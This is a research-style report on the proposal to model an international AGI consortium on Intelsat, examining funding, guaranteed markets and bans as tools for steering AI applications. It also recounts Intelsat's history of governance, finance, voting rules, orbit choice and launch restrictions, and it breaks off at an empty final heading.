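# Intelsat as a model for AI: could an international consortium steer AI applications with funding, guaranteed markets and bans?

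## What is the proposal, and where does it come from?

In March 2025 the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar suggested that an international consortium could promote good uses of artificial intelligence (AI) through "a mixture of funding, market creation, and prohibitions on unsafe applications". They made the suggestion in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. The proposed consortium would resemble Intelsat, which built and ran the first global satellite communications system, but would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant thinking tasks.

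MacAskill and Hadshar wrote little more about the three instruments than the sentence that names them. That sentence closes a short passage on satellites, and the one before it adds only that nobody yet knows which AI applications will predominate and that people have some influence over the outcome. They did not name an application worth promoting or banning, or discuss who would choose and how much money would be needed. Their closing list of questions for future work covers membership, voting shares, the sharing of benefits, enforcement and the spread of technology. The most relevant is the last, which is about how a consortium could hold back dangerous capabilities while spreading beneficial ones. None of the questions concerns how to pay for applications or create a market for them.

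Intelsat began with an American law, the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, which created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite system with other nations. In 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members invested capital, paid for their use of the system and voted in proportion to that use. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to carry the moon landing. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973. Domestic satellites, regional systems and finally fibre-optic cables then competed for Intelsat's traffic, and its members privatised it in 2001.

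### Why Intelsat and not the Manhattan Project or CERN

Earlier writers on international AGI projects had usually looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, or to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar thought both comparisons were misleading because AGI is a general-purpose technology, and they expected its main uses to be commercial rather than military or scientific. They saw communications satellites as a closer match. Telephone traffic paid for the satellites, although the US government also wanted a victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. Forethought later described the Intelsat model as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure.

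This expectation matters for the three instruments because a consortium can try to influence the sellers, buyers and prices of a commercial technology, whereas a weapons programme has no ordinary customers whose demand a consortium could increase.

MacAskill and Hadshar also pointed out several of the comparison's weaknesses. They expected the military uses of AGI to matter more than those of satellites. They noted that the US government had developed much of the early satellite technology and had a monopoly on launchers, whereas private companies lead the development of AGI and own almost all of the specialised chips. A consortium for AI would therefore start with much less control over the industry. It would also need more money. MacAskill and Hadshar cited estimates of about $23 billion for today's satellite communications market and over $600 billion for the AI market, so an order large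 enough to redirect the satellite market might have little effect on AI.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

MacAskill and Hadshar described their suggestion as differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones so that they arrive first. As a precedent, they cited the US government's use of Intelsat to obtain high-orbit satellites, which worked with cheaper ground stations. The government did this because it feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a system mainly for rich countries.

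The term dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Existential Risks*. He argued that if a technology is feasible and promises large profits, somebody will probably develop it despite a ban, because the world contains many independent powers and has limited means of monitoring them. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but not where a single breach could be fatal. People can still affect how fast different technologies develop, and possibly their order. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

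Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made this advice closer to a procedure. A government or funder picks one specific risk, surveys all the technologies that affect it, and considers which of them it could delay or speed up. It might delay those that raise the risk. It might also advance safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less harmful; defensive technologies, which protect against it; or substitutes, which deliver the same benefit with less danger. The method requires that someone can foresee what a technology will do and that someone can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible, and they offered the method as one way to generate policy options, to weigh alongside others.

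Solar power is a substitute of this kind. *Differential Technology Development* recounts that it began with high research costs and could not compete with fossil fuels. But the price of a solar module falls by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubles, so after ten doublings it is about 11 percent of the starting price (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Early support that increased shipments therefore brought forward the date when solar power could compete without help.

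The method suits AI less well. Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, warned that differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and mix good with bad. This is awkward for MacAskill and Hadshar, who preferred Intelsat to the usual models because AGI is general-purpose. Deciding which technologies to promote can also be hard. In his paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, both as a danger to humanity and as a technology to promote, since it could help with the other dangers.

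One way round the problem is to sort the uses of AI rather than the technology as a whole. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published the day after the Intelsat report, calls this "differential application development", which means accelerating beneficial applications without trying to reshape the underlying AI. Forethought's researchers thought this more promising than slowing down risky developments, because one willing funder can start a useful project, whereas a developer who holds back may only leave room for a competitor. They also conceded that market forces might swamp the effort, and advised funders to look for applications that the market rewards poorly. On this view, payments would matter much more than bans, whereas the Intelsat report lists funding, guaranteed markets and bans without favouring any of them.

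### Three instruments, and what they act on

An application is something people use an AI model for. A capability is something the model can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. For example, estimating the likelihood of future events is a capability. A health ministry could use it to warn of epidemics early, and an army could use it to plan a surprise attack.

MacAskill and Hadshar gave no examples of their instruments at work, so the following are hypothetical. The consortium might directly fund a team to build a forecasting system for governments. It might create a guaranteed market by having its members promise to buy an AI system for cancer screening once one reaches a stated accuracy. It might also ban companies from offering a model that gives instructions for making biological weapons.

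Direct funding and guaranteed markets differ mainly in when the sponsor pays. Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for work before anyone knows the result. With pull funding, the sponsor promises the money in advance but generally does not spend it until somebody has achieved the goal, as the Market Shaping Accelerator (2023), a University of Chicago programme that promotes such schemes, points out. Prizes work this way, and so do advance market commitments (AMCs), which are binding promises to buy a product, or to top up its price, once it exists and meets a set specification. If a project fails, the sponsor bears the loss under a grant and the developer bears it under a prize.

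The kind of funding that suits an application depends on how well the sponsor can describe what it wants. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* that policymakers ask whether they can spell out the work, specify a successful solution, and identify the people most capable of producing it. Success is easy to specify for a forecasting system, because the sponsor can compare its forecasts with what later happens. It is harder to specify for an AI system that helps people reason about ethics, because people disagree about what a good answer is. A sponsor could still give a grant for the ethical system, but it would struggle to write the rules of a prize.

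A ban on an application binds those who sell or use the system, and there may be very many of them, whereas a ban on a capability binds the few companies that train the largest models and takes effect before anyone has used the model. A mistaken capability ban also does more harm, because it removes the good uses of that capability along with the bad. The 2025 sentence mentions only applications.

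### From one sentence to a draft treaty

MacAskill returned to the subject in January 2026 in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which is mostly about capabilities. He objected that existing proposals, including his own, would bring all development of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) inside the international project. This would stop outside companies from developing the most helpful capabilities as well as the most dangerous. He wanted a project to limit capabilities that pose major risks, permit those that are generally beneficial, and encourage only those that help society deal with AI's risks.

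This is narrower than the earlier suggestion. In 2025 the consortium was to promote "beneficial and safe applications", which would presumably include cancer screening. In the 2026 note cancer screening is MacAskill's example of something merely to permit. The encouragement goes to AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, the negotiation of agreements and rapid education, a group that he calls "artificial wisdom". (The vocabulary is loose here, since cancer screening and policy analysis are uses as much as they are abilities.)

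MacAskill also listed four ways governments could encourage such work: giving companies grants or subsidies, awarding prizes, making advance market commitments (perhaps based on technical benchmarks), and having the international project build the systems directly. Grants, subsidies and direct building are push funding, while prizes and advance market commitments are pull funding. He did not say which method suits which capability, or how much any of them would cost.

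He was more specific about what to prohibit. He worried most about AI that could fully automate AI research and development, because it could make further progress extremely fast and leave little time to respond. He therefore proposed giving the project a monopoly on training runs that exceed a compute threshold (a set amount of computation) and also aim at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes and profit from them, which MacAskill thought would make the plan easier for industry to accept. He acknowledged that the rule might miss a dangerous capability and that outsiders might retrain a permitted model into a forbidden one. He was willing to accept slightly more danger from AI in exchange for the helpful capabilities, and a supporter of a blanket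 ban would probably disagree with him most about that tradeoff.

A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), sets out MacAskill's design for the organisation, called "Intelsat for AGI", and includes a plain-English draft of its treaty. The United States would hold just over half of the votes. The stated aims include preventing "destructive or destabilising applications", and MacAskill sees the chance to ban certain particularly dangerous uses outright as one advantage of a monopoly on AGI. To limit capabilities, the draft treaty lets members train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) only with the organisation's approval, and under oversight to verify that the model does not gain the ability to automate AI research. The treaty also limits uses, through a commitment not to use AI to violate the sovereignty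 of other countries.

It has no grant programme for applications, no prizes and no advance market commitments. The one large advance purchase MacAskill discusses in the companion note is of computer chips, to reduce uncertainty for their suppliers. The payments and the institution therefore appear in separate notes, and nobody has yet written rules for how the institution would make the payments.

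Forethought presents the proposal as tentative. In 2025 MacAskill and Hadshar did not claim that a multilateral project is the right approach to AGI, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project. They wrote that their model is moot if centralising the development of AGI is both undesirable and avoidable. By 2026 MacAskill was less neutral. He tentatively judged an international project both feasible and desirable, though he worried about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power, and expected many of his specifics to be wrong. The introduction to the notes, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), describes most of them as work in progress from a line of research that the group does not currently plan to pursue. MacAskill has since published on other subjects, including the character of AI systems and moral public goods.

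The idea has therefore received little development or criticism, and it faces three tests. First, each instrument has to work for AI on its own: a grant must produce something that companies would not have built anyway, a promised purchase must specify a product that the buyer can check, and a ban must catch dangerous systems without stopping useful ones. Second, the instruments have to work together, even though the companies whose models a consortium restricts are likely to be the ones it wants to build its preferred applications. Third, the consortium has to attract members. European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat but found that they lacked the technology, whereas the leading AI companies already have the technology and most of the chips.

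## How was Intelsat governed and paid for?

The United States could have built a satellite system without partners. Before the first large meeting with European governments, the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) noted that no other country had developed and launched communications satellites. American diplomats thought Europe would need several years to launch one on its own rockets, and many more to run a competing system. Congress and President Kennedy had nonetheless committed the country to a shared system. According to Forethought, they did so before consulting any foreign government and with little idea of how the sharing would work.

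### Why the United States shared

Part of the reason was the space race. On 14 April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. Vice President Lyndon Johnson responded with a report recommending a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. Kennedy put both to Congress on 25 May. In the same speech, Kenny Grosselin notes in the *Space Force Journal*, Kennedy asked for $50 million to speed up work on the satellites. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race overall, but the United States led in communications satellites, so a working system could give it an early victory.

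The government also hoped to keep developing countries from becoming communist, to spread American culture there and to draw their economies away from the former colonial powers. Commercial demand would not have achieved these aims, because most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe. Forethought argues that a system imposed by one country would have spoiled the propaganda victory. The US State Department's list of objectives for 1964 combined American "political and technological leadership" with service to poorer countries and a chance for others to invest. But the President told officials in a 1966 directive, part of the White House's *National Security Action Memoranda*, to encourage selected poorer countries to build ground stations with their own resources.

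The last reason was that the United States needed foreign consent. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and for an international call one of them is in another country. Other governments would have to build these stations or let Americans build them. The satellites also needed radio frequencies, which countries allocated through an international body where each had one vote. The United States did not need foreign engineers, but with AI it depends on its allies for the technology too. Forethought notes that Dutch and Taiwanese companies supply parts of the chip industry that nobody can currently replace.

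### From the 1962 Act to the interim agreements

Congress first had to settle who would own the American share. Joseph Pelton, who spent two decades at COMSAT and Intelsat, recounts the dispute in *Commercial Space* (2025), a special issue of the spaceflight history journal *Quest*. Senator Estes Kefauver wanted public ownership, Senator Robert Kerr wanted the telecommunications companies to take the lead, and Kennedy proposed a private company under government oversight. Opponents held up the bill in the Senate for several weeks. A State Department official later told the COMSAT History Project that the opponents relented in return for extra hearings on foreign policy.

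The Communications Satellite Act became law in August 1962, and the new company, COMSAT, dates its formation to 1 February 1963 (COMSAT 1978). Telecommunications carriers and the general public each received half of the shares and six seats on the board, and the President appointed the other three directors. In June 1964 COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares at $20 each, and investors applied for more shares than were available. Pelton recalls that the company chose this sum when it expected to need scores of low-orbit satellites, but three high-orbit satellites turned out to be enough for a global network.

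COMSAT would have preferred to deal with foreign countries one at a time, but the Europeans refused. In March 1964 Abram Chayes of the State Department reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that the British and French governments attached "enormous" political importance to a common European position. The Europeans' spokesman wrote the same month that they were determined to negotiate together. The United States in turn insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

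Chayes also described a plan for COMSAT and the US Defense Department to share one satellite system. The European governments considered it politically impossible, and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join if the American military reserved half of the system. The US military later set up its own satellites.

The US State Department paper suggested that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the first years, while the United States had a monopoly of rockets and satellite technology. It predicted that the Europeans would let COMSAT manage the early system only in return for assurances about the permanent one. The United States had invited the Soviet Union to talks several times but was determined not to wait for it. Tubby's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* reported that when the two countries met in 1964, American negotiators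 explained why the United States would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

The interim agreements of 20 August 1964 followed the bargain the State Department had predicted. They gave the United States temporary control and obliged the members to negotiate permanent arrangements, with a target date of 1 January 1970. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains both agreements. Governments signed the first. Each government then either signed the second, the Special Agreement on money and contracts, or named a telecommunications body to sign it. COMSAT signed for the United States and the Postmaster General for Britain.

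A committee of these signatories governed the system and gave instructions to COMSAT, which managed it. COMSAT was also the largest owner and had the most votes, and one of its vice presidents, John Johnson, chaired the committee.

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit on 6 April 1965. COMSAT had ordered it from Hughes Aircraft before Intelsat existed. It could carry either 240 telephone circuits or one television channel across the Atlantic. Pelton puts the capacity of the undersea cables at thirty-odd circuits, or about 70 with special equipment. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, about two years later than the agreements had planned but only eight years after Kennedy's speech.

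### Where the money came from and where it went

Each member had a quota, a percentage that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American quota because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The agreements put the cost of the satellites and their control equipment at $200 million. COMSAT's 61% quota came to $122 million, well below what it had raised from its shareholders. Britain owed $16.8 million, France and West Germany $12.2 million each, and the Vatican City $100,000. Within four weeks of joining, a member had to pay its share of what COMSAT had already spent, so the Europeans helped pay for a satellite they had not chosen. If the committee wanted more than $200 million, members could decline to contribute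 more, and their quotas would shrink as others paid instead. The budget did not cover ground stations or rocket development.

The committee set the charge for using the satellites high enough to cover running costs, repay the capital over time and give investors a return. It credited the capital repayments and the return to members in proportion to their quotas. A country that provided 5% of the capital and made 5% of the calls would get back roughly the capital part of its charges, leaving it to pay 5% of the running costs. If it made 10% of the calls, it would also pay the other members for the use of their capital.

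The permanent agreements tied investment more closely to use. Under the 1971 Operating Agreement, which the Government of Malta has published, Intelsat recalculated each member's share every year from its actual use, with a minimum of 0.05%. Members whose shares rose compensated those whose shares fell. The agreement initially capped members' net capital and outstanding commitments at $500 million. The board had to keep the return on capital as close as possible to the cost of borrowing on world markets, after allowing for risk.

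Intelsat's ordinary revenue went on running costs and back to its investors, so it did not build up a large surplus to spend on good causes. It did give away some satellite time for health and education, in a programme that Pelton led. A consortium run this way would need to keep some of its members' return or ask them for extra money to subsidise AI applications.

The prices Intelsat charged its members fell a long way under these rules. By Pelton's account, a telephone circuit went from $64,000 a year to $32,000, and then to $10,000 by the early 1980s. Callers did not necessarily benefit, because Intelsat did not control what its members charged the public. Most of its owners were national telephone monopolies, which could keep their own prices high and spend the savings on other services.

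Members also hoped their money would bring them contracts, and European governments saw Intelsat as a chance to build up their aerospace industries. Under the 1964 agreement, COMSAT and the committee had to look for the best equipment at the best price. They were to spread work among member countries, in rough proportion to their quotas, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. This rule did little for countries whose industries were behind, because their bids were rarely comparable. Pelton writes that large, established firms such as Hughes and TRW in the United States won most of the early work, and that European companies later won contracts for ground stations and satellite parts.

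According to the UK Foreign Office text, members and their companies could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for work on Intelsat's own system. The licence excluded information about rockets, the technology with the clearest military use. Forethought describes it more broadly, as free access to all inventions and technical data.

### How the interim voting worked

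The United States initially held 61.0% of the votes, according to the annex to the 1964 agreement. Forethought gives 60.1%, probably because two digits were swapped. The other eighteen quotas add up to 39.0%, which leaves 61.0% for the United States. The rules for new members also support the annex's figure. When a country joined, everyone else's quota shrank in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17% in total, so the founders would keep at least 83% of their initial shares. For the United States, 83% of 61.0% is 50.6%, in line with the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought also reports. Starting from 60.1%, the result would be 49.9%, and the United States could have lost its majority.

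The committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If it failed, a simple majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary business, so the United States could win alone. Fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's fee as manager, required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. The United States had 61.0 votes, so proposals on these matters needed 73.5 and it could not pass them alone. The other members had only 39.0 votes together, so the United States could veto any proposal.

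The Europeans had 30.5 votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 (3.75 + 2.75 + 2.0). The United States needed 12.5 votes beyond its own, so a united Europe could block its proposals. For some decisions, however, the requirement dropped to 8.5 after sixty days without agreement. The United States could then pass them over united European opposition if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported it.

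| Members voting with the United States | Their combined votes | Enough at first (12.5)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

The United States and Britain, the second-largest member, were together a tenth of a vote short of being able to settle these matters by themselves. Canada, Australia and Japan each had leverage too, because if the Europeans voted together, the United States needed all three on its side.

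The lower requirement applied only to the choice of satellite for the basic global system, and to budgets, contracts and launches for that system and for the experimental satellite before it. Charges, COMSAT's fee and the terms for new members always needed the full 12.5. The negotiators had made it hard to obstruct building the first system, but left the Europeans more influence over what it would cost to use.

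As Intelsat grew, the requirements stayed at 12.5 and 8.5 while the founders' quotas shrank, so Canada, Australia and Japan soon had fewer than 8.5 votes between them. But the newcomers also had votes, and many were outside Europe, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, which had all joined by the end of 1965. Once non-European newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they and the three allies could supply the full 12.5 (8.5 × 0.956 + 4.4 ≈ 12.5). From then on, the United States could in principle outvote a united Europe on all fourteen matters without waiting sixty days, if everybody else agreed with it.

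The committee seldom went that far, and made most decisions unanimously. Pelton describes an early quarrel over NASA's offer to pay for a modest new satellite to support its crewed missions. The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use. Johnson, the chairman from COMSAT, persuaded the committee to accept the plan. Switzerland had two votes and could not have blocked it alone.

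### What the permanent agreements changed

Negotiations for the permanent ("definitive") agreements began in February 1969 and took more than two years. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise on which the final draft was based. The agreements needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members, together holding two-thirds of the quotas, so they could not take effect without the United States. They came into force on 12 February 1973, three years behind schedule.

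The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) sets out three governing bodies:

- The Assembly of Parties consisted of the member governments and normally met every two years. It considered general policy and long-term aims, mostly through recommendations, and it decided on amendments to the main treaty.
- The Meeting of Signatories consisted of the telecommunications bodies that had invested. It met every year and made general rules on charges, ground stations and the allocation of capacity.
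- The Board of Governors met at least four times a year and ran the system. It approved budgets and contracts and set the actual charges.

Each member had one vote in the Assembly and one in the Meeting of Signatories, where important decisions needed two-thirds of those voting. (Forethought's table lists the Meeting's votes as weighted by use, but this does not match the treaty.) Only the Board weighted its votes. It had about twenty governors for the largest investors or groups of investors, and up to five more for regional groups of at least five members, however little they had invested. So poor countries gained an equal vote on general policy and some seats on the Board, while the large investors kept most of the power over spending.

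No governor could cast more than 40% of the Board's votes, whatever share of the capital they represented. The Board divided any excess equally among the other governors, which helped those with small shares most in proportion to their existing votes. If the United States held 50% on a board of 21, each of the other twenty governors would gain half a percentage point. A governor with 1% would then have 1.5%, while one with 10% would have 10.5%.

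The United States also lost its absolute veto. An important decision could pass in either of two ways. At least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes could approve it, and a country with 40% could block that route by itself, since the rest had only 60%. Alternatively, all the governors except three could approve it, regardless of how many votes they held. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to be sure of stopping a proposal. (Pelton remembers the interim committee as needing three members besides the United States to pass a decision. The 1964 agreement contains no such rule, and he may have had the Board's four-governor minimum in mind.)

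COMSAT lost its position as manager more gradually. It kept a contract for technical and operational management until February 1979, six years after the agreements took effect, while an international staff under a director general took over. It remained the American investor. Investment no longer earned a country any preference when Intelsat awarded contracts. Intelsat now had to invite bids from all over the world, and if the best bids were equal, it had to choose the one that would most encourage worldwide competition.

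American negotiators had expected to lose influence in 1973 and had tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Forethought interprets the arrangement as a trade in which the United States gave up later influence in return for speed and control over early decisions, including the type of satellite. Both sides accepted the trade because they expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought concedes that a country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to promise to give up influence later. Its allies would also have less reason to accept that promise, since they might have no bargaining power left by the time the permanent negotiations began.

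## Did Intelsat steer its technology through money, guaranteed demand and bans?

Intelsat's most important early decision was its choice of orbit, which is also MacAskill and Hadshar's example of a consortium steering a technology. In the summer of 1960, AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, that it wanted to build its own satellite system, with satellites orbiting at medium altitude, a few thousand miles up. Intelsat instead used geostationary satellites, which orbit at 22,300 miles. At that height a satellite takes exactly a day to circle the Earth, so it stays above the same point on the equator.

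### Funding and the choice of orbit

A medium-altitude satellite rises and sets, so a ground station has to follow it with a steerable dish and have a second dish ready for the next satellite. Two stations can exchange calls only while the same satellite is in view of both, so continuous service takes dozens of satellites. Pelton told SpaceNews that AT&T proposed 50 to 100 satellites and about 25 ground stations. A geostationary satellite is always in view across roughly a third of the Earth, and three can serve almost everywhere except the polar regions.

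AT&T had technical reasons for its choice. The rockets of the time could reach a lower orbit more easily, and a geostationary satellite would need a sophisticated system to hold its position. According to the magazine *Invention & Technology*, the company's engineers also saw no way to suppress the echo on such long connections. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up 22,300 miles and down again, so a caller waits half a second longer for a reply.

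The US government cared more about coverage. Forethought argues that AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, which would also have struggled to afford its complicated ground stations. The Defense Department preferred geostationary satellites too, because it hoped for simple ground stations that troops could carry.

This account of what AT&T would have done is plausible but not certain. According to Science News's *Science Past from the issue of October 22, 1960*, AT&T told the FCC that a worldwide system of fifty satellites would cost an estimated $170 million, including $70 million for ground stations. It also priced an $82 million version that would link only America, Europe and Hawaii. AT&T had therefore at least considered global coverage, though it might have started with the smaller system. The first geostationary ground stations were expensive too. They had dishes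 100 feet across and cost as much as $10 million each, according to the historian David Whalen's *Communications Satellites*.

Intelsat had little to do with the original choice of geostationary satellites. The engineers Harold Rosen and Donald Williams began designing a light one at Hughes Aircraft after the Defense Department cancelled a fighter whose radar Hughes was supplying. Whalen tells the story in *That's As High As It Will Ever Get*, an essay for the Mercurians, a group of communications historians. By 1960 Hughes had the basic design it would use for the next three decades, but its managers wanted a partner to share the risk. NASA took up the idea in August 1961 as an experiment called Syncom. The first Syncom failed in February 1963 and the second succeeded that July.

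COMSAT then turned down a joint offer from AT&T and the electronics company RCA to build medium-altitude satellites, partly because of the cost. It ordered Early Bird from Hughes on 16 April 1964, four months before Intelsat existed. COMSAT described the satellite as a test of whether geostationary orbit would work commercially, so the question was still open when other countries joined. Intelsat's members helped settle it by paying for the first global network's larger satellites, which COMSAT ordered for them from the American company TRW in June 1966.

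The American government influenced the technology more than the consortium did. It paid for most of the Syncom programme, and it gave the American role in the global system to COMSAT instead of AT&T. In *The Origins of Satellite Communications 1945-1965*, Whalen concludes that AT&T and Hughes developed most of the technology privately, and that government intervention pushed AT&T aside and established geostationary orbit as the standard. A later report by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999), says instead that no individual company would take the financial risk of a global system. AT&T's investment in satellites casts doubt on that claim, since the company designed and paid for its own experimental satellite, Telstar.

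It is also unclear for how long the intervention changed the outcome. Whalen notes that geostationary orbit was the only orbit used commercially for communications until the 1990s. If it was so much better than other orbits, AT&T or a competitor would probably have adopted it eventually, in which case the government brought the change forward by some years. That would still count as differential technological development, but the steering came from a NASA research contract and a decision about who the buyer would be, both of which preceded the consortium.

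### Government purchases and protection from cables

Early Bird filled slowly. By the end of 1965 it was providing 150 "half-circuits", each one end of a telephone link, although it had room for 240 complete circuits. COMSAT lost money on its satellite operations until the last quarter of 1967 and relied on income from investing its shareholders' cash.

NASA was the most important early customer. It needed to stay in touch with its Apollo spacecraft and tracking ships. To meet that need, COMSAT ordered a second series of satellites from Hughes in November 1965 and bought three transportable ground stations. In January 1967 one of the new satellites began the first full-time satellite service across the Pacific, which ordinary callers could also use. NASA was thus an anchor customer, a large buyer whose committed purchases make a new product worth supplying. Whalen writes that NASA's network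 accounted for much of the system's early use.

In July 1967 President Johnson approved a broader commitment, which his adviser Walt Rostow circulated as *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967). The government would use the global commercial system for its general communications wherever it needed satellite circuits, provided that circuits of the right type and quality were available in time, at the regulated price or a reasonable cost. It could still build separate satellites for "unique governmental needs", or when the President judged that the national interest required them, but their capacity had to be limited to what was essential for those needs.

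This was a weaker promise than an advance market commitment. It specified no quantity, price or duration, so a satellite builder could not have borrowed money against it. It was also not much of a change in policy. A 1969 *Report of the Economic Committee on Domestic Satellites* describes the same policy for communications within the 48 contiguous states: the government bought commercial services wherever possible and built its own facilities only for special requirements.

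The exception covered a good deal of military traffic. The memorandum encouraged selected allies to pay to use the Defense Department's satellites instead of building their own. The department also bought commercial capacity. In 1999, the Senate committee's report still listed it among the agencies that bought services directly from COMSAT, but gave no amounts.

Even when the government was willing to buy satellite capacity, there was a question of whom it would pay. The telephone carriers wanted to buy capacity from COMSAT and resell it, while COMSAT wanted to sell directly to large users. In July 1966 the FCC (1966) concluded that it could lawfully authorise direct sales. NASA obtained a direct contract for Apollo, and in August 1969 COMSAT was asking to continue it, according to a letter in the Office of Telecommunications Management's *Telecommunications Authorized Users, 1969-1972* (1969).

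The carriers' own purchases mattered more in the long run, and here regulators protected the satellites from cheaper competition. In the late 1960s, during a dispute over the use of cables and satellites, one FCC commissioner argued that carriers should use whatever was most economical. The majority replied that on this test the FCC should never have authorised Early Bird. A half-circuit in the existing transatlantic cables cost about $28,000 a year, including a return on the investment, whereas COMSAT charged the carriers $45,600 for one by satellite, or 63% more. (Whalen writes that Early Bird offered its capacity at almost a tenth of the price of cable. He is probably comparing the cost of building each circuit, not what the carriers paid.)

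The FCC approved both satellites and cables, and for years it set guidelines for how carriers should divide their overseas circuits between the two. The government had also pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it would prefer satellites to new cables wherever either was practical. AT&T handled almost all international calls from the United States, so this pressure could create far more demand than a promise about government traffic. Telephone customers bore the cost, which did not appear in any public budget. By 1978 about two-thirds of all transoceanic communications went by satellite.

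### One price for busy and quiet routes

Intelsat charged every user the same rate for the same type of service. This helped countries with little traffic. Most of a satellite's cost is fixed, so the cost per circuit is higher when few people use it.

Suppose that a satellite over a busy ocean carries 900 circuits at a cost of $2,000 each, and one over a quiet ocean carries 100 circuits at $10,000 each. The 1,000 circuits cost $2.8 million in total, so a uniform price of $2,800 per circuit covers them. Users on the busy routes pay $800 more than their service costs, and users on the quiet routes pay $7,200 less, without anyone having to vote for a subsidy or find the money for it. The uniform price covers only the satellites, however, and each country still had to pay for its own ground station.

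Intelsat could charge a uniform price and still cover its costs only while it had few competitors on the profitable routes. A rival that served only the busy ocean could charge $2,500 and make a profit. To match it, Intelsat would have to charge $2,500 everywhere, and would lose $300 on each of its 1,000 circuits. Forethought reports that something like this eventually happened. Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices, and the rule against price discrimination extended the cuts to poor countries, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. The rich members, who had supplied most of the capital, then had less reason to support the organisation.

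### Refusing launches to competitors

The 1967 memorandum also contained the main restriction on competitors. It let the United States refuse to supply space technology critical to building communications satellites if the recipient would use it in a way inconsistent with a single global system. The policy covered complete satellites and rockets, their components, engineering drawings, manufacturing processes and launches, but not ground stations or ordinary scientific publications. Officials would judge each request separately and did not have to believe what the applicant said about its plans. They could enforce a refusal through existing export licences.

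*Beyond the Ionosphere* (1997), a NASA history edited by Butrica, describes how this policy developed. The first version, from September 1965, was stricter and made help conditional on written assurances. American officials loosened the wording two years later because they had come to think regional systems were inevitable and hoped to draw them into Intelsat. They also worried that a harsh policy would encourage the Europeans to build a competing system.

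Enforcement depended mainly on control of rockets. In November 1968, before the talks on Intelsat's permanent agreements, a memorandum by the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management, *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), observed that no country could set up a regional system without launch services. It called launch services the one area where the United States could protect its commitments to Intelsat. The office therefore advised against promising even Canada a launch for a purely domestic satellite unless the promise protected Intelsat's interests, because France would then ask for the same.

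France and West Germany were already planning an experimental satellite called Symphonie. French officials had discussed using it for television, links with French-speaking Africa and educational programmes in Quebec. The American embassy in Paris doubted that even France had decided what it was for. In October 1968 NASA offered to launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides could agree on its "experimental character". A French official complained that the American definition seemed to rule out regular government traffic.

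Symphonie's directors interpreted the offer as a refusal to launch any working commercial system, and chose a European rocket, Europa II, although it looked less certain and more expensive. Europa II failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in 1973. The directors then approached both superpowers. The Soviet Union could not offer a launch before 1976, so France and West Germany accepted the American conditions in June 1974. Two Symphonie satellites were launched from Florida, in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* recounts that the contract allowed them to serve experimental and humanitarian purposes but not commercial ones.

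In this case the restriction worked as the United States intended. Two rich countries had built a communications satellite but could not sell its services.

### Permission for separate systems

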